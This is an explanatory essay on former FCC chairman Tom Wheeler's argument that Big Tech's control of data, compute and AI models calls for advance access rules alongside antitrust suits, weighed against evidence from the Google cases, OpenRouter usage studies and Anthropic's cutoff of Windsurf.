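# Tom Wheeler on AI, market concentration and Big Tech competition

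## Who Tom Wheeler is and where the argument comes from

Tom Wheeler is an American businessman, author and former regulator. From 2013 to 2017 he chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that oversees telephone, broadcasting, cable and internet networks. He now writes on technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and at the Harvard Kennedy School. Wheeler argues that the companies that came to dominate the internet are using the same resources to dominate artificial intelligence. He thinks antitrust suits are too slow to stop them, so the government should set rules for them in advance.

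The argument relies on a few technical terms. A foundation model is a large AI model, expensive to train, on which developers can build many different applications. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run such models, and most developers rent it from cloud companies. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, such as an application to an AI model. Interoperability is the ability of different companies' systems to work together, so that customers can combine them or switch between them. Data portability is the narrower ability of users to move their data from one service to another. Wheeler uses "Big AI" to mean the few companies that control advanced models and the resources behind them. In Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), he names data, compute and the models themselves as chokepoints, meaning inputs that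 AI developers cannot do without and that a few companies control.

### From the trade associations to the FCC

Wheeler worked in the cable and wireless industries before he regulated them. According to his Brookings profile, *Tom Wheeler*, he led the cable television trade association NCTA and the wireless trade association CTIA, and he started or helped start several cable, wireless and video businesses. The profile also lists consulting work for Gerson Lehrman Group and Third Bridge, which connect investors with industry experts, but it names no clients.

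Brookings takes money from the companies Wheeler criticizes. The disclosure under Brookings' *Big Tech won. Now what?* (2023) lists Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta as general, unrestricted donors and says that donations do not influence the findings. Wheeler's position runs against those donors' interests, so the donations are unlikely to explain it.

The FCC decision that most shaped his view of AI is probably the Open Internet Order of February 2015. It passed three to two, with Wheeler in the majority and commissioners Ajit Pai and Michael O'Rielly dissenting, as the law firm Wiley reported in *FCC Adopts New Net Neutrality Rules and Imposes Title II Regulation*. *Protecting and Promoting the Open Internet* (2015), the FCC's official text, bans three practices. Broadband companies may not block lawful content, services or harmless devices. They may not throttle traffic, which means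 slowing it down because of its content or the service it comes from. They also may not favor some traffic in return for payment or to benefit an affiliate. The first two bans have an exception for reasonable network management, but the third has none because the FCC regarded paid priority as a business practice with no engineering purpose.

In addition to these bans, the FCC adopted a catch-all rule against unreasonably interfering with users or the companies trying to reach them, and a duty to disclose prices, fees, data caps and network performance. It gave the rules a firmer legal basis by classifying broadband as a telecommunications service under Title II of the Communications Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Landmark Open Internet Order Released by FCC* (2015) explains that the core of Title II requires terms to be just and reasonable and bars companies from discriminating unreasonably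 among customers. The agency waived 27 other provisions of the title and said it did not plan to set rates across the industry.

The FCC did not have to find that any broadband company had market power, because a broadband provider stands between its subscribers and everyone who wants to reach them. But Wheeler's proposals for AI apply to dominant companies, so somebody would first have to decide which companies are dominant.

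The FCC repealed the order in 2017 under Chairman Pai, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the agency's attempt to bring the rules back. Other rules that an agency makes without new legislation can also be repealed or struck down, which is one reason to want Congress to act.

### An old duty to serve everyone

The principle that Title II applies to communications is much older than the telephone. Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman (2020), in *New Digital Realities; New Oversight Solutions in the U.S.*, trace it to medieval English common law, under which a ferry operator had to carry anyone who wanted to cross and a tavern keeper had to feed hungry travelers. (They concede in a footnote that historians disagree about the origin.) The Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860 required telegraph operators to transmit messages impartially and in the order they arrived, including messages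 from other companies' lines. Railroads came under a similar duty to treat shippers fairly, which the Interstate Commerce Commission oversaw. Lawyers call a business with such obligations a common carrier. A rule that requires a supplier to serve customers on fair terms, even those who compete with it, is called a nondiscrimination rule.

Wheeler gives this duty some of the credit for the internet. In Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026), he recalls that government researchers who began linking computers in the late 1960s ran their network over existing telephone lines, and that nondiscriminatory access to those lines helped the experiment grow. In a Brussels speech, *Tenth Anniversary of EU Open Internet Regulation* (2026), he then extended the point to AI. He argued that the internet companies that once needed protection from network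 owners now own what the next generation of developers needs, and that the open internet must give way to "Open Intelligence".

### Lawsuits afterwards or rules beforehand

Wheeler distinguishes antitrust enforcement from competition policy, which people often confuse. Antitrust enforcement means case-by-case lawsuits against companies that have broken competition law. Wheeler uses "competition policy" to mean rules set in advance for all dominant providers to keep a market open. He drew the distinction most clearly with Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, in Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025), a response to the remedies ruling in the government's case against Google's search business. A lawsuit concerns particular past acts by one company. A court that finds a violation can stop it and try to repair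 the damage, but it has no general authority to design a competitive market.

Wheeler also argues that antitrust suits take too long. In their 2020 paper, Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman cite the government's case against American Express, which began in October 2010 and ended at the Supreme Court in June 2018. They argue that, whatever the merits of the ruling, eight years is too long for a digital market. Baer and Wheeler (2026) repeated the complaint in *Too little, too late* in September 2026. Wheeler still sees a use for antitrust, but he wants a regulator working alongside the courts.

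### "Break them open"

Wheeler had most of this argument in place before ChatGPT existed. In April 2020 technology executives were warning that regulation would hand the lead to China, whose government backs a handful of "national champions". The notes that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook took into a Senate hearing in 2018 included the line that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. Wheeler (2020), in *Digital Competition with China Starts with Competition at Home*, answered that the United States could never collect more data than a country of nearly 1.5 billion people and would have to out-innovate it, which takes many competing firms. He noted that T-Mobile and Sprint had sold their merger, from four national carriers to three, as a way to beat China in 5G, while China was going from three 5G licenses to four. (He disclosed that as FCC chairman he had rejected a similar merger.)

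Wheeler wanted the big technology companies to share their data. Data isn't used up the way coal is, so any number of companies can use it, and sharing it takes nothing physical away from the company that collected it. His slogan was therefore "break them open" rather than "break them up". His main precedent is AT&T, which settled an antitrust suit in 1956 by agreeing to license its patents, about 8,600 of them for free, including those on the transistor. According to research Wheeler cites, new patents rose 25% over the next five years in the fields the settlement opened, relative to similar fields it did not open, and young companies accounted for most of the rise.

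That is good evidence that opening a monopolist's assets can help newcomers, but weaker evidence against relying on antitrust, since the opening resulted from an antitrust suit. Wheeler's other example fits his remedy better. Britain's competition authority ordered the largest banks to let customers share their account data with other firms through common APIs, and about 200 companies were offering services at the end of the first year. But that count does not show how many customers switched or what they saved, and account records that customers agree to share are very different from the mass of text and images used to train an AI model.

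Wheeler's argument has changed since the 2020 paper, in which he wrote that capital could buy "creativity, intelligence, and computing power" but that newcomers lacked data. By 2026 he counted compute among the chokepoints.

### An agency for digital platforms

Four months later, Wheeler made the proposal with Phil Verveer, a former FCC counsel, and Gene Kimmelman, a former antitrust counsel at the Justice Department. Axios' *Former government officials argue for a new tech agency* (2020) presented it as an alternative to rewriting the antitrust laws or relying on lawsuits that might fail under the existing ones. Others shared the idea. Kimmelman had published his own paper on a digital regulator that February, according to the Shorenstein Center's *Digital Platforms & Democracy* page, and Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge had argued for a Digital Platform Act in a book for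 which Wheeler wrote the foreword.

The new Digital Platform Agency would hold the largest platforms to two common-law duties: a duty of care, to identify and reduce the harm their services do, and a duty to deal, to give others impartial access to an essential service. It would use what Wheeler calls agile oversight, which sets expected outcomes and revises standards as technology changes, without prescribing how companies operate. In the process described in *Appendix 3* (2020) to the paper, the agency identifies a risk and convenes a Code Council of industry and public representatives, which drafts a code of conduct to a deadline. The agency then approves or rejects the code. An approved code is binding, and the agency enforces it. If the council fails, the agency writes the rule itself.

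Part of this comes from experience. One of the three authors, evidently Wheeler, had helped create the wireless industry's consumer code as an alternative to regulation and later, as a regulator, pressed the industry to add a provision on unlocking phones that customers had paid off. The major carriers went along, but not every company did, and they resented it. Drafting the original code had also taken "innumerable hours" because every participant had a veto. Similarly, the electricity industry's reliability body issued voluntary policies from 1968 until the blackout of 2003, after which Congress made the standards mandatory. Both examples are reasonably good evidence for enforcement, but rather weak evidence that a council of rivals would be quick.

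### *Techlash* and the objections

Wheeler's book *Techlash* (2023) places the proposal in a longer history by comparing the present to the Gilded Age of the late 19th century, when industrialists made their own rules until government stepped in. At the book's launch, recorded in Brookings' *Techlash* (2023), Wheeler said that industrial-era agencies had copied the management of the companies they oversaw, with rigid rules and layers of supervisors, and that a digital regulator should copy digital companies instead. He said he had learned this from running the FCC under a 1934 statute. By then, Democratic senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch had introduced a bill for a digital platform commission, and Bennet called Wheeler the "progenitor" of the approach.

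Michael Nelson of the Carnegie Endowment, who had worked on telecommunications policy in the Clinton White House, liked the idea but gave it a one in a thousand chance. He expected regulated companies to capture the regulator and lobby for rules that favored them, with campaign money helping them succeed. The senators present largely agreed about the money. Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2024), in *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation*, asked why the expertise should sit in one agency when AI touches everything the government does, and how that agency would hire people whom companies pay millions. Wheeler replied that the agency would lend its experts to other agencies, and that the government has to try to hire such people.

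In that interview, Wheeler said chief executives used to tell him that tight rules stifled innovation. Three times he tried rules based on effects, and they complained of regulatory uncertainty. He concluded that they wanted no regulation at all. He may be right about the executives, but one version of a rule can be too rigid and the next too vague, and vagueness is a problem that agile oversight can't avoid.

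Wheeler can point to the European Union's Digital Markets Act as a working example of regulation that sets expectations for large platforms and leaves them to show how they comply. In November 2026 he told McCarthy (2026), in the interview *Ex-US media regulator Tom Wheeler*, that "we have a lot to learn from the EU".

### What happened after 1996

The United States already tried something like competition policy with the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Digital technology was erasing the lines between telephone, cable and broadcasting, and the act invited companies from each business into the others. Congress told the FCC to find and deal with the chokepoints that established companies controlled, and the agency responded with more than 100 rulemakings and other actions. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), Wheeler wrote that "scale won" despite these efforts.

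In broadcasting, ownership became much more concentrated and local programming weakened. In telephony, mergers largely reassembled the old AT&T, which an antitrust suit had broken up in the 1980s. Local cable operators merged into a couple of national companies. Wheeler attributes this consolidation to the attraction of scale. When long-distance calls became a cheap commodity, AT&T moved into local service. When new rivals entered local service, the incumbents sold voice, video, broadband and mobile in bundles that were hard to leave. He expects AI companies to expand similarly, from models into applications, as competition lowers model prices.

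Wheeler concludes that competition policy needs "eternal vigilance", and that lawmakers should regulate how the owners of a technology behave, because they cannot predict the technology. But the 1996 act can also be read as evidence against his approach. It set rules in advance and had an expert agency to apply them, and the industry consolidated anyway, partly because the act removed the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own. Nelson's account at the *Techlash* launch supports this reading. He remembered a slim draft in 1994 that grew over two years into a "monster bill", as each part of the industry wrote in language to hold back the others, followed by seven years of lawsuits. Nelson still thought the act had helped to unleash the internet. But if he is right about how it was written, an AI law would face the same lobbying before any regulator could start overseeing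 the industry.

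## How control of data, compute and models could entrench a few companies

Wheeler gave the current version of his argument in *From open internet to open intelligence*, a January 2026 Brookings essay adapted from his Brussels speech. He starts with the internet platforms. When they were small, they relied on open technical standards that let anyone with an idea launch a product, and many of them campaigned for open broadband networks, the cause behind the Open Internet Order. After they became dominant, they closed their own systems, kept control of the data they had collected, steered customers to their own products and made it hard to leave. Wheeler says they denied newcomers the openness that had helped them grow, and that they are now doing the same in AI.

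Wheeler worries less about the models themselves than about what people build on them. He expects most of the economic gain from AI to come from applications in fields such as medicine, manufacturing, education and government, as it did with earlier technologies. A few companies that control the data, compute and models those applications need could charge all of them for access, or take over the profitable ones.

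This history gives the companies a motive and a method for entrenching themselves, but they can do so only if rivals can't get the same inputs elsewhere. Data, compute and models differ a good deal in how easily rivals can find alternatives.

### Data

Wheeler gives less evidence about data than about compute or models. In the speech, he says the platforms "collected and then hoarded previously private information". A company can keep this data from rivals by storing it in formats that only its own systems can read, by refusing to connect with other services, or by signing exclusive licenses. Openness would mean data portability, interoperability and "shared access" for other developers. Wheeler doesn't say which data the companies would have to share or who would pay for the sharing. He also faults the platforms for eroding privacy, and passing personal data to more companies could easily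 erode it further.

OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI companies without owning a search engine or a social network, which suggests that data is not a chokepoint, at least for training. Private data probably matters more for applications. An assistant that manages someone's mail and calendar needs to read them, and Google already holds both for many people. Data portability would help a rival there, roughly as Britain's banking rules helped new financial services.

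### Compute

Wheeler's case is stronger on compute. He says Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capability. In the speech, he links the figure to a page of cloud statistics on the website of AAG, an IT company. A month earlier, at a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025), he had applied the same fraction to the United States alone.

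The best-known market figures measure spending. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google 63% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, and another count, in Cyprus Mail's *Cloud market grows 25 per cent as enterprises move beyond AI pilots* (2025), gives them 66%. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), which uses newer Synergy data, reports 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google, or 61% together. So "two-thirds" is about right, or slightly high, as a share of spending. It is less certain as a share of capacity, because cloud sales leave out the computers that companies run for their own products and include storage, databases and other services that have little to do with AI.

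The trend supports Wheeler's argument better than the fraction does. Cloud spending grew 55% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, reaching $168 billion. Newcomers should have their best chance when a market grows that fast, yet the three companies' combined share barely fell. SpaceX, which had bought the AI company xAI, reached a 3% share, and Anthropic and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave reached 2% each.

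Wheeler says companies could use this position against rivals through preferential access, bundling, long contracts and opaque prices. A cloud company with its own AI model could, for example, reserve the newest chips for itself, or discount compute for customers who also use its model. Wheeler describes these practices as hard to observe, and he gives no case of a cloud company depriving a rival of compute. The difficulty of observing them is a decent argument for making the companies disclose their terms, but it leaves open how much harm the practices do now. Openness in compute would presumably mean that outside developers could rent it on the same terms as the cloud company's own AI team.

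He also asks whether the spending on data centers is meant to improve AI or to create the "ultimate bottleneck". It could easily do both. His figure of over $5 trillion by 2030 ($5.2 trillion in the speech) is a worldwide projection by the consulting firm McKinsey, so it can't show how much of the new capacity three companies will own. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites a more useful Bloomberg estimate, of spending that very few companies can match. Microsoft, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon were expected to make $610 billion of capital investments in 2026, about triple the amount of two years earlier.

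Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), partly agrees with Wheeler. In August 2026, he said the biggest risks to competition in AI lay in the chips, power and construction that models require, but he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026).

### Models

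Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek made the economic case for expecting concentration among model developers before Wheeler's essay, in a 2023 Brookings working paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. Training an advanced model is expensive, but the developer pays for it once, however many people use the model, and serving one more customer costs comparatively little. Suppose training costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $10 a year. A company with 100 million customers spends $20 per customer in the first year, while a rival with 10 million spends $110. The larger company can charge less and still have more money for the next model.

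Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning one company can supply it more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition among less capable models, which many companies can afford to train. They also warned that a monopoly in models could spread to the applications built on them, a concern Wheeler shares.

Three years later, they look right about the competition behind the frontier but only half right about the frontier itself, which has a few leaders instead of one. One reason may be that serving customers costs more than it does for ordinary software, since every answer uses chips and electricity. Another is that models go out of date quickly, so the leader has to keep paying for training, and each new generation gives rivals another chance.

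Wheeler relies on a different mechanism, lock-in. Most leading models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the model private and sells access through an API. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights. Applications written for a closed model come to depend on its particular features, which the provider can change. Wheeler's example is OpenAI's change to its GPT-3.5 endpoints, the addresses to which applications send their requests. He writes that hundreds of applications "faced costly migrations" but doesn't say what the migrations cost. The example is thin, but the general problem is real, because users of a closed model have to move when the provider retires it, while users of an open-weight model can keep running an old version indefinitely.

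As evidence that lock-in is widespread, he cites figures showing that closed models have about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Usage is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The figures come from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), in which Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through a single connection. They combined its price and usage records with scores from two public rankings of model performance. MIT Sloan dates the observations to May through September 2025.

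OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market for model access. The study leaves out chatbot subscriptions, a large part of the AI business, as well as models that people run on their own computers. Wheeler presents its results as though they described the whole market.

Within that small market the findings are striking. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average but scored only about 10% better, and open models usually caught up with a new closed model in three to six months. Some customers paid more for a closed model that scored worse than an open one. Extrapolating to the whole market, Nagle and Yue estimated that switching in such cases would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025. (Scaling up from 1% of a market is risky, and their own estimates run from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.)

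They list lock-in from switching costs as one possible cause of the result, alongside trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models, but say they can't separate these causes. Lock-in is rather unlikely to be the main cause, given the marketplace they studied. Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, because its purpose is to let them swap models. If customers kept choosing closed models where switching was that easy, they probably had other reasons. Lock-in could still be serious for companies that build directly on one provider's API, but this study doesn't measure it.

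The 80% figure is also out of date. In June 2026 the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter. Usage jumps when developers test a new model, so one snapshot may exaggerate the change, but it is still a very large change in less than a year. Revenue has probably shifted less. If closed models still cost six times as much, they would collect about 73% of the revenue with 31% of the tokens.

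Ordinary businesses appear to have moved much less. Fortune (2026) reported in September that only 3.6% of businesses using Ramp, a corporate spending platform, used open-source or Chinese models. That figure counts businesses, while OpenRouter's counts tokens, so a few heavy users could account for much of the difference. Ramp's data may also miss companies that run an open model on a rented server and pay only the cloud bill. Even so, closed models still seem to have most business customers.

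AI prices have so far fallen, although Wheeler predicted that control over models would make costs rise. Fortune reported that OpenAI's effective price had dropped 38% since the start of August and Anthropic's had dropped 22%.

### Distribution

Wheeler also lists distribution among the resources that made Big Tech dominant. In AI, distribution means putting a model in products people already use. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) points out that Google has built its Gemini models into search, Gmail, Maps and YouTube. Google's users get Gemini without asking for it, while a rival has to persuade people to install something new and give it their data.

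Phones are similar. Apple decided to use Google's models instead of spending hundreds of billions of dollars developing its own. The deal gives Google another route to customers, but it also shows Apple's strong position, since Apple controls the phone and could choose its supplier. Opening up phones would mean letting users pick a different assistant and giving that assistant the same access to the device.

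OpenAI became the best-known consumer AI company with no phone, browser or search engine of its own to promote ChatGPT, so distribution hasn't determined who leads the consumer market so far. Defaults may matter more from now on, because people have less reason to look for a better assistant once the free one on their phone is good enough.

### Two of the three leaders are newcomers

Ramzanali and Wheeler name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant model builders. Only Google fits the January essay's account of Big Tech becoming Big AI. The other two are startups, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple are not named even though they had enormous amounts of data, money and customers. This suggests that control of those resources alone does not determine which companies dominate.

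Wheeler could reply that the startups are not really independent. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *Antitrust enforcement can deflate the AI bubble before the public pays* explains that cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend heavily on cloud computing, and then record that spending as revenue. They also record a profit when their stakes rise in value. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

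These ties support part of Wheeler's thesis, because they show that the cloud companies can profit from AI even when their own models fall behind, and that the newcomers needed the cloud companies' compute to compete. But sharing in the newcomers' profits is not the same as controlling them. Anthropic has two cloud companies as investors and can use the rivalry between them to bargain with each, and it now sells enough computing services itself to appear in the cloud rankings. To show that Big Tech controls the newcomers, Wheeler would need evidence that an investor had used its stake or its cloud contract to decide what they build, what they charge or whom they serve, and the January essay offers no such evidence.

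Critics deny that the AI market is closing to competition. *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, lists OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral and xAI as active rivals and says that evidence of durable market power "remain[s] elusive". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, also considers AI dynamically competitive, meaning that companies compete mainly by replacing one another's products with better ones. On this view, a large market share today is weak evidence of future market power.

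The model business is competitive and changes fast, with new releases almost weekly and falling prices. Cloud computing is more settled, as Amazon has led for well over a decade and Microsoft has been second for years. The number of AI companies is weak evidence of competition if most of them rent their computers from the same three suppliers.

### DeepSeek and the price of catching up

Wheeler once emphasized how open the model business was. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model nearly as good as the best American reasoning models, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. Wheeler responded with an essay in TIME, which Brookings reprinted as *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025). He expected the big American companies to use DeepSeek as a reason to escape regulation, and argued that DeepSeek showed the value of competition. A hedge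 fund had built DeepSeek, while China's government was backing Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. In the United States, Google's engineers had a chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT came out, but Google's managers held it back, perhaps to protect its search business, which OpenAI did not have.

In the same essay Wheeler called AI an "openly available commodity". DeepSeek had learned from open models, used less computing power and then released its own work for others to use. A year later he called models the "final bottleneck", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier position. If a hedge fund can nearly match the leaders with less compute, then neither compute nor models can be much of a chokepoint. The American Enterprise Institute's *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy* drew that conclusion, taking DeepSeek as proof that former FTC chair Lina Khan and her allies were wrong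 to think newcomers couldn't match Big Tech's data, algorithms and computing power.

Wheeler's best defense is probably Nagle and Yue's finding that customers stayed with closed models even when open ones were cheaper and better. Models can be technically interchangeable without customers treating them that way. This defense was stronger in January 2026 than after open models took over most of the traffic on OpenRouter.

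AEI's conclusion also goes too far, because DeepSeek followed an approach that others had already paid to develop. Catching up costs much less than leading, which is consistent with Vipra and Korinek's distinction between the frontier and the rest of the market. Most developers can use open models to avoid relying on the three leaders if they can accept a model that is a few months old, but open models are less helpful to a company whose customers insist on the best one available.

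### If the boom ends

Brookings summarizes Wheeler's November 2026 essay, *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026), as a warning that a "railroad-style AI bust" could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railroads went through something similar after the panic of 1893, when bankers reorganized many bankrupt lines into a few large systems.

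The sums at stake make a bust easy to imagine. J.P. Morgan estimated that AI products would need to bring in $650 billion a year to give investors a 10% return on the projected $5 trillion of infrastructure. In the cloud market, Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told Haranas that many newcomers would find it very hard to profit and that he expected consolidation.

A bust would probably hurt the newcomers most. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have other profitable businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI. The cloud companies would also lose money on their stakes in the newcomers and on unneeded data centers, but they could survive the losses and buy what was left. That outcome could support Wheeler's thesis, even though OpenAI and Anthropic are now the strongest evidence against it.

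The government can use antitrust law to challenge such a merger before it happens. But American merger law makes an exception for a failing company with no other realistic buyer, so this power would be weakest in the situation Wheeler fears.

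## Why Wheeler wants access rules as well as antitrust suits

Wheeler's main example of the limits of antitrust is the government's case against Google's search business. He and Bill Baer analyzed it for Brookings in September 2025, just after the judge ordered remedies. They think the case shows why the AI market also needs rules about access to its inputs.

### Five years to a remedy

The Justice Department and 11 state attorneys general sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, after a ten-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had acted illegally to maintain a monopoly. He announced remedies in September 2025, and Baer and Wheeler thought appeals could delay a final outcome until 2027 or 2028.

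The government had asked for structural changes. It wanted to end Google's payments to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, which included about $20 billion to Apple in 2022, and raised the possibility of making Google sell the Chrome browser or Android operating system. Mehta refused to order a sale because Google had not used those assets to impose the illegal restraints. He banned exclusive deals for default placement but let Google keep paying for non-exclusive deals. Google must also share some search data with rivals on "commercially reasonable terms", and a technical committee will help the government check that it complies. The head of DuckDuckGo, a small rival, called the decision a "nothingburger".

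Generative AI explains much of Mehta's restraint. ChatGPT did not exist when the government sued, and he wrote that the technology "changed the course of this case". He found AI companies better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades. Baer and Wheeler were less convinced. Google still had about 90% of the world search engine market in August 2025, and one study found that it had handled 373 times as many searches as ChatGPT in 2024. These figures don't show that Mehta was wrong, because he was predicting how the market would change. But he was uneasy about making predictions, and complained that the case required him to "gaze into a crystal ball".

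Baer and Wheeler mainly object that antitrust law addresses past conduct. Mehta relied on AI companies to compete with Google, yet he could do little to keep the AI market open, because the suit was about search contracts. Some of those AI companies also depend on Google for computing power.

Other scholars were happier with the ruling. ProMarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025) concludes that Mehta mostly did a good job of fitting the remedy to the offense and was right to refuse a breakup. His data-sharing order is roughly the kind of access rule Wheeler recommends, but courts can impose such rules only on a company that has already lost a monopoly case.

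### The appeals, and "Too little, too late"

The case is now before the federal appeals court in Washington. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July 2026 enforcers asked the court to uphold the monopoly finding and stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others. The states argued that Google would otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly ruling. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for oral argument as early as December 9, 2026, so Baer and Wheeler's forecast of 2027 or 2028 looks about right.

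Baer and Wheeler returned to the subject in September 2026 with "Too little, too late", which argues that slow enforcement after the fact can't keep pace with technology markets. That month, in a separate case that the government had won, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to break up Google's advertising technology business. Google keeps its advertising exchange and the server publishers use, but it must change how the exchange runs auctions. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* notes that the government has failed in all three of its attempts to break up a major technology company, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

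An antitrust case can succeed without a breakup. Vasant (2026) argues in *Google adtech monopoly decision prioritizes speed to bolster competition* that Brinkema's conduct rules will probably bring in competition faster than a breakup would. Wheeler would probably welcome that, since he has long preferred to open companies up rather than break them up.

Wheeler concludes from the delays in antitrust suits that the government should act sooner, but critics conclude that officials who misjudge a market after years of gathering evidence would do worse with less. The FTC lost its monopoly case against Meta in late 2025, when Judge James Boasberg found, based on how people actually used social media, that Meta had strong competitors. RealClearMarkets' *Let's Learn From Meta's Antitrust Case What Not To Do With AI* (2025) argues that social media had changed faster than the agency's theories, and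 that AI is changing faster still. Bloomberg Law's *FTC's Meta Loss Shows Enforcers in a Bind Against Tech* (2025) agrees about the delay, noting that even when an agency wins, it proposes remedies for a market a decade removed from the one it first studied. The International Center for Law & Economics cites the law professor Jonathan Barnett, who warns that acting early means presuming that large companies' practices are harmful and making the companies prove otherwise.

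The critics' argument is strongest against rules that require officials to predict which company or product will matter in five years. A rule against cutting off customers because they compete with the supplier requires much less foresight. But Wheeler's approach has been slow too. He and his coauthors proposed their digital agency in August 2020, two months before the government sued Google. Congress has not created the agency, while the lawsuit has led to a monopoly ruling and binding remedies.

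### What the access rules would require

In a May 2026 essay, Wheeler and Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposed access rules for AI models. They worry that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell model access to application developers while also selling competing applications. Their rules would bar model providers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. Providers could not cut off a customer because it competes with them, or slow its service while favoring their own applications. They also could not use data from their customers, or from watching what those customers do, to copy those customers' products.

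The essay says that payments for model access passed $37 billion in 2025, triple the previous year's total, citing the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. That number is probably too high. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, take the same figure from Menlo's annual report on generative AI in business, which suggests that it includes spending on finished applications. In a footnote, they give Menlo's figure for model APIs alone as $8.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025. If that was spending for the quarter, $37 billion for the year is plausible, but if it was an annual rate, model access came to much less. The case for access rules doesn't depend on the total, since a small market can still supply an input that many startups need. Nine out of ten companies in the summer 2025 class of the startup program Y Combinator were building their businesses around AI.

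*AI Neutrality* came out four months before the essay and turns the principle into a draft statute. In addition to the general ban on unjust discrimination, the draft prohibits several specific practices:

- bundling a model with products that customers don't need in order to use it
- giving affiliated companies priority when computing power is scarce
- charging customers for switching models or for using several at once
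- using a customer's confidential business information to compete with its application

Providers would also have to publish their prices, their service policies and their grounds for refusing customers.

Wheeler had made a similar proposal before. *AI Neutrality* lists his November 2025 Brookings essay on OpenAI's request for federal support among earlier calls for neutrality or related rules. In the essay, he drew lessons from government support for private railroads, according to a summary on his Bluesky account, tewheels.bsky.social (2025).

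Wheeler wants rules for dominant providers only. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft would cover anyone who offers a foundation model across state or national borders, which avoids having to decide who is dominant. Because the draft has no size threshold, a new company trying to win its first customers with an exclusive deal would face the same rules as Google.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

The proposals rely heavily on one case. Windsurf makes a coding agent, a program that writes software on request, which used a version of Anthropic's Claude by default. By April 2025 Windsurf was earning $100 million a year, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for $3 billion. The press reported a deal in early May. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf it would end the company's API access to Claude models within five days. Some Windsurf users left for competing products.

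Anthropic gave two reasons. A spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", and two days after the notice, co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Wheeler paraphrase this as a refusal to sell to a company "entering a rival's orbit", which is broader than what Kaplan said, although OpenAI did not own Windsurf then and never did. Ramzanali and Rajan add that Anthropic had a further incentive because it sells its own coding agent, Claude Code, but they offer no evidence that this was the motive.

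OpenAI's purchase fell through. Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's leaders and license its technology, and another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest. By November 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, and its default was again based on Claude.

The rule Ramzanali and Rajan drafted might not have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, charging it more or giving it worse service, though they say it would have. The draft protects "similarly situated" customers from "unjust or unreasonable" treatment, and Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not in the same situation as other customers. If computing power really was short, Anthropic could also have defended giving priority to customers who were likely to stay, because the draft forbids favoring affiliates in a shortage but doesn't forbid rationing.

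The rule would at least have made Anthropic defend its decision to somebody. A simpler rule requiring, say, six months' notice would have prevented most of the harm to Windsurf's users without making Anthropic supply a rival forever.

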